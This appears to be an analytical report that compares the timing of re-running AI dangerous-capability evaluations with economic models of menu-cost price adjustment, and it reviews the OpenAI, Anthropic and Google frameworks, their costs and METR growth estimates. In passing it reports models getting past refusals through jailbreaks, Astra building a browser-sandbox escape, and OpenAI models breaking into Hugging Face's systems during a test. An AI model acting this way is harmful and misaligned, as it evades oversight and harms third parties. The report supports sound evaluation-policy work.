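# When to Re-run Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: Fixed Schedules, Thresholds and the Economics of Price Adjustment

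## Out-of-date prices and out-of-date capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. AI developers run these tests before releasing their most capable models and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. A result describes the model as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools, and users may find better ways to prompt it. Someone must then decide whether the old result still holds or whether to spend time and money on testing again.

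Economists have studied for decades how firms decide when to change their prices. After a firm sets a price, its costs change, and the price is no longer the most profitable one. Changing the price is also costly, so the firm has to choose when to do it. In some economic models, firms change prices on a fixed schedule or at random times. In others, they change a price once it is far enough from the most profitable one. AI developers face much the same choice between a schedule and a threshold when they decide when to re-run capability evaluations, and the research on prices gives them a well-developed way to think about it.

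OpenAI had to decide which evaluations to re-run in August 2026, when it put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, having already assessed the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied the update, combines new tests with reused results. The company re-ran most of its biology tests. For cyber attacks it relied on tests of near-final checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved shortly before the final version, and reasoned that it had added no training meant to advance hacking skills after that point. It skipped one of a group of three biology tests because the majority decides the group's result and the other two had already come out below the warning level. OpenAI kept the same risk ratings as in July. On the two biological design tests it repeated, Sol scored slightly lower than the July version (5.27 percent against 7.6 on one, 12.55 against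 13.7 on the other). The repeat tests found almost nothing new, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that without running them.

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with more computing power in parallel for each answer. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treated the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI did not re-run its safety evaluations for GPT-5 in the equivalent setting. Each time, the developer relied on its own estimate of how much the model had changed.

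### What the tests measure, and how results go out of date

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, frames the underlying question as what a model can enable a particular actor to do. Evaluators can't test this by letting a model help with a real attack, so they use substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind such tests, describes the usual steps. Evaluators list the ways a future system could cause harm, identify the weaker abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, design tasks that stand in for those abilities, and have the model attempt them. If the model shows the early abilities, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions. This process assumes a large enough gap between the early ability and the dangerous one for evaluators to notice in time.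 The safety buffer is the gap a developer keeps between the capability level that triggers action and the level it considers dangerous.

One of OpenAI's biology tests, an example of a stand-in task, has 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its warning level at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and both August models scored above it.

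A full evaluation is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, with expert review and a serious effort to draw out what the model can do. A screening test takes much less effort and is usually automated, and a developer uses it to decide whether to run a full evaluation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, estimates that comparisons on automated benchmarks take days. Expert-led tests of a model near a level of concern take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. In the most realistic tests, novices attempt a simulated version of a harmful task with and without the model's help. These tests may be too demanding to run on every model.

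So developers often start with a quick comparison, and a model that looks clearly weaker than one already judged safe may need no further evaluation. A larger assessment can also state its conclusion as a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports capability and risk evaluations from which the company concluded that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

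A model can score low because it is weak or because evaluators did too little elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to get its best performance. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what models can do as agents, especially newer models. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

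This report often refers to two kinds of change made after a test, fine-tuning and new scaffolds. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that the original training produced. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. A new scaffold doesn't change the weights, but it may let a model that could only write a hacking plan carry it out by running commands, reading the errors and trying again. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools but pass it with tools that appear later.

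An evaluation result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so a model may show abilities months later that could not be elicited at launch. The Forum suggests leaving room for such gains or treating each result as valid for a limited time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of a model with fixed weights remains valid until the developer's next update, and that results would start to expire on their own if models learned continually from their users. Continual learning would be harder to deal with, but the essay overstates how long results stay valid for models with fixed weights.

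The capability gap is the difference between what a model can do now and what its last full evaluation found. Developers can't measure this gap directly between evaluations, so they need a proxy. One is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer trains a new model with three times the compute of the old one, using methods that need half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute rises sixfold. Effective compute is a rough measure of capability, and it doesn't reflect the addition of a new scaffold, because that involves no training.

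### The firm's problem

A bakery sells a loaf for $4.00. Flour becomes more expensive, and the bakery would now charge $4.20 if changing the price cost nothing. The price gap is the difference between a firm's current price and the price it would choose if changing were free, which here is 20 cents, or about 5 percent. But changing the price requires new labels and the manager's time, which cost about the same whether the change is 5 cents or 50 cents. Economists call this fixed cost the menu cost, after the cost of printing a new menu.

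Whether the bakery should change its price depends on how much the gap costs it. *Price-Setting with Menu Costs* (Rognlie, 2022) gives a standard form of the problem, in which x is the price gap, measured in logarithms and so roughly a percentage. When costs in the wider economy are steady, the firm loses ½x² in each period, and it pays a fixed amount ξ in any period in which it changes its price. It tries to minimize the total over time, giving somewhat less weight to later periods. Because the loss grows with the square of the gap, a 10 percent gap costs four times as much as a 5 percent gap. A very small gap costs almost nothing, so a sensible firm tolerates it.

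Economists classify their models by what triggers a price change. Under a time-based rule (economists say "time-dependent"), the chance of acting depends on the calendar or on the time since the last action. In the Calvo model, the best-known example, every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price in each period, however wrong the price has become. Under a threshold-based rule ("state-dependent"), one acts when the gap, or a measure standing in for it, passes a set size. The menu-cost model leads to a rule of this kind. A bakery follows a time-based rule if it reprices every January, and a threshold-based rule if it reprices whenever the price of flour has changed by a tenth.

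An AI developer can run a full evaluation every six months, wait until a screening score or effective compute has risen by a set amount, or combine the two approaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one company a score of zero on frequency for promising to evaluate "on an ongoing basis". It recommended tying the frequency to both a fixed period and the change in effective compute.

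### How far the two problems match

| The firm | The AI developer |
|---|---|
| Price gap | Capability gap |
| Menu cost | Cost of a full evaluation |
| Profit lost while the price is wrong | Risk from a capability that nobody has noticed |
| Inflation, which moves the best price steadily | Steady progress in prompting, tools and scaffolds |
| A sudden cost shock | A large fine-tune |

The posted price corresponds to the recorded test result, and the best price to what the model can actually do. A firm closes the gap by changing its posted price. An evaluator closes it by correcting the recorded result, which doesn't make the model any less dangerous; the benefit comes from the safeguards that the developer adds in response. The cost in the second row also includes limited access and time, not only money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers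 often share a single access point with other testers, hit its usage caps, and cannot run thorough evaluations in the time before deployment.

The last two rows matter for the choice of rule. If all prices rise by 2 percent a year and nothing else happens, the bakery can work out its gap from the date alone, but it can't once the price of flour jumps. Similarly, the time since the last evaluation is a fair guide to the capability gap while prompting and tools improve steadily, but a poor one just after a large fine-tune.

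No published work appears to connect the economics of price adjustment with the timing of AI evaluations, so the comparison is this report's own analogy. The research closest in form is on when to retrain ordinary machine-learning models that go stale as their data change. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), an operator decides with each new batch of data whether to keep the old model and accept the wrong answers that staleness causes, or to spend resources on retraining it. A strategy's cost is the sum of both over all batches. The bakery faces nearly the same problem. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the decision on forecasts of future performance and notes that few papers address the question directly, although it arises throughout industry. A stale model's wrong answers are common enough to count, whereas a developer guarding against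 a biological attack hopes never to observe the loss it is trying to prevent.

Work on AI evaluation has addressed related questions. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a quantitative model of how testing over time can give early warning of dangerous capabilities, and considered policies that take effect when danger crosses a set threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts preferred evidence-based triggers to calendar schedules alone for deciding when to update risk models, which is a different task from repeating an evaluation.

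Three papers also propose practical rules for evidence that has aged. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI systems in general, a change to the system can make a piece of evidence invalid or mark it for a retest. Evidence marked for a retest can support an existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't support expanding that approval. The scheme combines the two kinds of rule, since a change triggers the retest and a date limits how long the old evidence can be used. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues for repeating only part of the work. Task definitions and scoring procedures can often carry over, while claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the tested version changes materially. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which deals with research papers about AI, likewise calls a full rerun after every release costly and often unnecessary,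 and suggests change triggers or a preset review date.

The analogy has limits. A firm knows its own costs and sales, so it can largely see its price gap, but a developer may learn the size of the capability gap only by running the evaluation it hoped to postpone. The firm also bears most of the loss from a wrong price, whereas the harm from an unnoticed capability would fall mainly on other people. Finally, economists use these models to describe what firms do, while the question about evaluations is what developers should do. Evidence that most bakeries leave a price alone for a year would not justify a developer waiting a year to test again.

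## How much a model can change after its evaluation, and what a new evaluation costs

How often a bakery should change its prices depends on how fast its costs move and how much new labels cost. Similarly, how often an AI developer should repeat a full evaluation depends on how fast the capability gap grows and how much the evaluation costs. The pattern of growth also matters, because a fixed schedule works better when the gap widens steadily than when it jumps.

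Developers cause some of the changes and know when they happen. Users, attackers and other companies cause the rest, which the developer may never hear about.

### Changes the developer makes

Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. It can continue until shortly before launch, so evaluators may have to test a checkpoint, an earlier saved version, instead of the final model. Some developers are trying automated measurements to confirm that the final version is still close to the tested one. The Frontier Model Forum considered these techniques unreliable in 2025 and reported that developers made cautious assumptions about what might change between the two versions.

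More training doesn't always raise a score. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than the July version on the two biological design tests that OpenAI repeated, although differences that small may be noise.

Post-training also affects how willing a model is to help, and evaluators can mistake a change in willingness for a change in ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares how often Sol and Astra, a later and more capable model, refused requests for forbidden hacking help. The requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them and Sol refused 59 percent, although Astra was much better at hacking. An evaluator who tested only the version that refuses could have recorded a low score for a very capable model. Some developers therefore keep special versions with fewer refusals for testing. According to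 the Forum, they do so because even attackers with few resources can get around refusals through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning.

A developer can also fine-tune a model for one field, such as biology. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk when they leave out versions trained to perform a dangerous task. When the essay appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the essay found limited evidence that the company was doing so. If nobody has tried this kind of fine-tuning, an evaluation may greatly understate what the model could be trained to do, even on the day it is run. The essay doesn't measure how much capability the extra training would add.

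The developer also decides how much computing power a model can use on each answer. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives results for one Google model at two effort settings. Raising the effort from "high" to "xhigh" added about one point to the model's score on the company's index of general ability, bringing it to 61, but lowered its score on one test of visual reasoning from 33.4 percent to 28.0 percent. The effect here was small, but it could be much larger for long hacking tasks, where UK AISI has found that a fixed computing budget can hide what a model is able to do.

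A developer has internal records of all these changes, so it can decide to test again whenever it finishes a training run or introduces a new effort setting.

### Changes made by others

A model that looks nearly harmless at a task can become much better at it with a new scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded with only 5 percent of flaws of a type called buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

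That example involves an old model, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on scaffolds because developers would train them directly for agent work, though they called this very uncertain. They also noted that scores on many other tests rise steadily while the underlying model stays the same. Changes outside the model therefore seem to raise scores both gradually and in occasional jumps.

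*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports on a $22,000 experiment in which Exgentic compared agent set-ups on identical tasks. The most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest, and the choice of scaffold was a major reason. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* explains why cost matters for safety. If the computing cost of a cyber attack falls from $100,000 to $1,000, many more people can afford it, even if the model's success rate hasn't changed.

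Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 2 percent of attempts, each attempt costs $50, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The expected cost of a success is $50 ÷ 0.02, or $2,500. If the price of an attempt halves, the expected cost falls to $1,250, but the success rate is still 2 percent, so an evaluation that records only that rate would show no change.

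Gemini 4 Neon costs about 17 percent less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released three weeks earlier, and scores slightly higher. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes falling prices as a general trend, with an ability becoming much cheaper to use soon after the best models gain it. A developer knows when it cuts its own prices but may not think of a price cut as a reason to repeat a safety test.

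Other companies' models can also make a result out of date. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators usually test models one at a time, while an attacker could use one model to plan and another to carry out the details. A model that was safe by itself in March might become useful to an attacker in June because a competitor released a model with the skill it lacked. The first developer would not have changed its model, so nothing in its own records would prompt a new evaluation.

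If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune it as well. Barnett and Thiergart argue that attackers are then on roughly the same footing as evaluators. The developer can't restrict access again if a later test finds a dangerous capability, so the evaluation before release is more important than any repeat.

Finally, evaluators and users get better at elicitation. How quickly this makes a result out of date probably depends on why the model failed. The Forum advises evaluators to separate easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a faulty tool, from real limits on what the model can do. Somebody may fix a faulty tool within days, but the result should last longer if the model failed because it didn't understand the biology. An evaluation report that explains why the model failed would therefore help a developer decide how soon to test again.

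OpenAI also treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. An evaluator therefore starts with a gap of unknown size, whereas a firm in the price models has no gap just after it changes its price.

Better elicitation can also make the safety buffer fail. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it could raise the early, weaker ability and the dangerous one at once, leaving the developer no warning period.

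### How often models change, and by how much

New models now arrive every few weeks. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, came out three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Many of these releases are small steps. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on the general index. A developer that ran a full evaluation after every release would spend most of its effort on models that had barely changed. But some steps are large. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks a model can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, double the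 figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the average growth in this measure at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the tenfold rate, the measure would grow by about 47 percent in two months, so the step to Opus 4.6 was about twice as large as expected. The two models came from different companies, so no single developer saw its own model's score double in two months. Even so, the best models were improving unevenly, and a schedule based on average growth would have been too slow for that step.

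The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, it had sped up by October 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear right answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

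This estimate affects how often a developer should re-run its evaluations. Suppose a developer chose a six-month interval in 2024 because it could accept the progress its models typically made in that time. If progress is now twice as fast, the same amount takes three months, so the interval should be three months. At 1.3 times the old rate it should be a little over four and a half months, and at 3 times it should be two. A developer that keeps the six-month interval is accepting more progress between evaluations than it did in 2024, even if it never decided to.

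The figure warrants caution. When METR included models from all developers, it found growth of only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. More importantly for re-evaluation, METR compared successive models and did not measure how much one model gains after its release, or whether dangerous biological skills grow as fast as scores on coding tests. The estimate is most useful to a developer that wants to apply an old model's results to its successor. Growth will probably keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

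### Astra: a change of rating within weeks

OpenAI's experience with Astra in August 2026 shows how quickly a new evaluation can change a company's view. OpenAI rated the cyber capability of its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, below the top level, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

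On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal tests of Astra "over the past few days" had shown significant advances. After considering these results and expert opinions, the company had decided the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of the paused activities were still on hold.

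OpenAI continued testing while it strengthened its safeguards. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the model could go, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws in training. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

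The first warning took a few days, and a firm conclusion took another 25. OpenAI acted on the warning without waiting for the conclusion, and later evidence supported that decision. If the preliminary tests had been wrong, the company would have delayed some of its work for less than a month.

A fixed schedule might have done much worse. OpenAI had assessed Sol in July, so a rule of one full evaluation every six months would have left Astra untested until January 2027, long after its planned release. In practice, developers test important new models before release regardless of schedule. Astra was also a new model still in development, so its results are weak evidence of how much a model can change after release. OpenAI did not explain what prompted the tests in early August, so the case can't show whether a particular trigger worked. It does show that one model's rating, even a recent one,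 can be a poor predictor of the next model's.

### What it costs to test again

Published cost figures cover automated tests much better than full evaluations. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a newsletter article from early 2026, gives the cost of running several models through the ten benchmarks that then made up Artificial Analysis' index. The table shows these figures alongside others relevant to the cost of an evaluation.

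| What the money or time pays for | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten automated benchmarks, one model | $547 to $2,486 | *Gemini Takes the Lead* |
| One run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, on a leading model | up to $2,829 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Nine models and nine agent benchmarks, 21,730 attempts in all | about $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
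| One task on a general index, Gemini 4 Neon | $6.44 and about 21 minutes | Artificial Analysis |
| One unpublished software flaw for a harder hacking test | $50,000 to $100,000 | Axios |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Bot Mutiny |
| Thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities | perhaps millions of dollars a year | *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* |

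The automated tests in the table measure general ability, but a screening test for dangerous capabilities could cost about as much if its tasks were of similar length. At Neon's price, a screening test with 100 tasks would cost $644. It would take 35 hours if the model did one task at a time, and far less if many copies worked in parallel. A large developer could afford to run the test every week.

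The cost of a full evaluation is much less certain. OpenAI's posts about Astra don't include how much money or staff time the evaluation took. The estimate of millions of dollars a year comes from a talk and is only an order of magnitude. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on four full evaluations. Each would then cost $500,000, about 200 times as much as the most expensive of the ten-benchmark runs. If the true ratio is anywhere near that, it makes sense to screen often and save full evaluations for when they are likely to matter.

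METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of the staff time. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. A typical evaluation in a single field would probably need less, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up research at the company, which is broader than a standard test of one model. But a developer has to cover several fields, and biology and hacking require different experts.

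For some developers, time may be a tighter limit than money. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that expert-led tests near a level of concern take up to a couple of weeks. A team that spent two weeks on each of Google's four models in turn would need eight weeks, but Google released all four in seven. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get.

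Slow evaluations also produce results that are already old when they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research, which covered the company's models as of July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

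A repeat evaluation may also need new tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is an example, and replacing such a test can be expensive. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that clients had asked for a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy those flaws on a market where, he said, the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

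Testing a capable model can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its rules for test environments. It now monitors all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the model in the monitored work.

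The cost of an evaluation varies with the model, unlike a menu cost, which is fixed. The Forum describes developers who start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to a level of concern, so a clearly weak model is cheap to test. Testing a model near the danger level requires experts, new tests and stronger containment. The cost therefore tends to be highest when the capability gap is large, which is also when the developer most needs the result.

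## The re-evaluation triggers in company policies and law

Because of this cost, developers will often want to put off a full evaluation. A written rule makes this harder because the developer has said in advance when it will run one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published such rules, and the European Union, California and New York have added their own requirements.

Several of these rules cover reports but not testing, so a developer can publish a new report that relies on old tests. A deadline for reports keeps the results current only if the developer has to run new tests to meet it.

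### Anthropic's fourfold threshold and its clock

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company committed to evaluating its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, combining a threshold with a fixed schedule. It also promised a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, wider than the fourfold step between tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early method set the share of compute for elicitation at 1 percent.

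The three-month interval caused problems within a year. Anthropic (2026) reported, in the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The company said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation, which improved the evaluations. Version 2 of the policy extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

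Anthropic missed the deadline by three days, which is a weak reason to extend it by three months. Its broader reason was that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This is believable because Anthropic also admitted in the same entry that some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. But Anthropic gave no figures for how much the extra days had helped, and the longer interval also doubled the time in which new scaffolds and prompting methods could build up between tests.

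Version 2 also dropped the sixfold buffer. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, because it had no way to confidently predict how a model would perform after further scaling. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The new version called only for informal estimates of how more training and research would change the results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the revised rule in detail. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, a kind of screening test, of new models and, where needed, existing ones. It wanted to know whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, which was the company's full evaluation. Either of two conditions was enough:

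- The model's performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, Anthropic did not have to test it further. But its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

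Effective compute measured performance, so a fourfold rise meant an improvement as large as Anthropic would expect from training the earlier model with four times the compute. Anthropic used calendar time for the other condition because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds. Economists would call this six-month condition time-based, but Anthropic adopted it as a substitute for a threshold it could not measure. The condition also set a maximum interval between full evaluations, which applied even if the model had passed no threshold.

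The speed of progress determined which condition came first. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month clock would run out first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the fourfold rise would take less than four months, so the threshold would come first. The combined rule therefore led to earlier tests when progress sped up, which a six-month clock alone would not have done. Under the original three-month clock, the threshold would have made no difference at either speed.

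Once a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment within about a month. Its staff had to identify the most likely ways the model could cause harm, test whether it had the skills to do so, and show that a realistic attacker could not get useful help from it. They also had to forecast informally how much training and elicitation might improve the results before the next round, so each evaluation included an estimate of how quickly it would go out of date.

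If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a danger level, it had to treat the model as having reached that level. If a model was only just below the level, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

### Anthropic's current deadline for reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. It must include evaluation results for each of these models, but the policy no longer sets a separate interval for running the evaluations. Anthropic can analyze similar models together if it justifies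 the grouping.

The threshold has changed in the same way. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any model it releases and judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings (such as an AI system sabotaging safety work inside the company) and automated research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analyzed before, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

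Anthropic's current rule still combines a fixed schedule with a threshold, but the threshold no longer has a number. The earlier threshold, a fourfold rise in effective compute, would have been hard to measure precisely, and Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. It was still a fixed quantity, whereas the company must now judge each time whether a model is "significantly more capable".

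The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, an outside review is compulsory when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. GovAI calls the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

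In practice, Anthropic still tests models at release. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5's skills in biology, hacking and AI research before launching the model in September 2026. In biology, the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher of two danger levels. On misalignment, Anthropic kept the overall conclusion from its August *Risk Report* (2026).

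Anthropic has also been revising the capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. In April 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In July it revised the research threshold again, so that a model would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company acknowledged that this threshold had been difficult to apply. Changing a threshold's definition can put an unchanged model closer to it or further from it, so old evaluation results may need to be reinterpreted even if nobody repeats the tests.

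### Google's staged assessment

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models and sets no calendar interval for evaluations. Its main danger levels are called Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. In the April 2026 version, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier.

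Google carries out a critical capability assessment, its full evaluation, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may make an exception for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model go through a shorter process first:

1. Google completes a post-training run and carries out a "material capability change assessment" on one or more checkpoints. Its staff consider where the model came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
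2. They compare it with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, looking for meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance.
3. If they find such a change, they consider whether it could materially undermine the reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. Google may run lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the danger levels.
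4. If the change could undermine those reasons, Google determines whether the new version needs another critical capability assessment before release.

This is a threshold-based rule in which the end of a training run prompts the first check. In step 2, Google compares the model with the last fully assessed version. This measures something close to the capability gap, and it means a series of small updates can together trigger a new full evaluation. If five updates each raise a model's score by 3 percent, every update looks minor compared with the version just before it, but the fifth version is about 16 percent better than the last fully assessed one (1.03⁵ = 1.159).

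However, the first check relies partly on general benchmarks, and a model can gain a specialized skill without improving much on them. Knowing how Google trained the model may help its staff notice such a gain. The process is harder to apply to changes made by outsiders, since a user can build a new scaffold without any post-training run at Google. The company tries to anticipate these changes by testing models with the scaffolds and computing power that people are likely to use later. It also monitors models after release and may revise its risk assessments in response.

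Google sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level as a warning that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. Google has to set it low enough to allow for the progress it expects before that assessment. If progress is faster than expected, Google may lower the threshold or run the tests more often. Without a fixed date for the next assessment, Google has to estimate both how fast the model will improve and how long it will go without a full assessment.

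When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the danger level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of stronger security and safeguards. If Google finds that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, since a warning that every new model sets off is of little use. However, the threshold Google announces before a test may then differ from the one it uses afterwards.

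Google can use its own experience as evidence about automated AI research. An attacker might put far more work into drawing out a model's biological skills than Google did in testing, but Google doubts that anyone will put much more effort into AI research than it does. If AI is speeding up Google's own research, the company can see this without a special test. In this field, at least, it can observe part of the capability gap directly, much as a firm sees its own costs.

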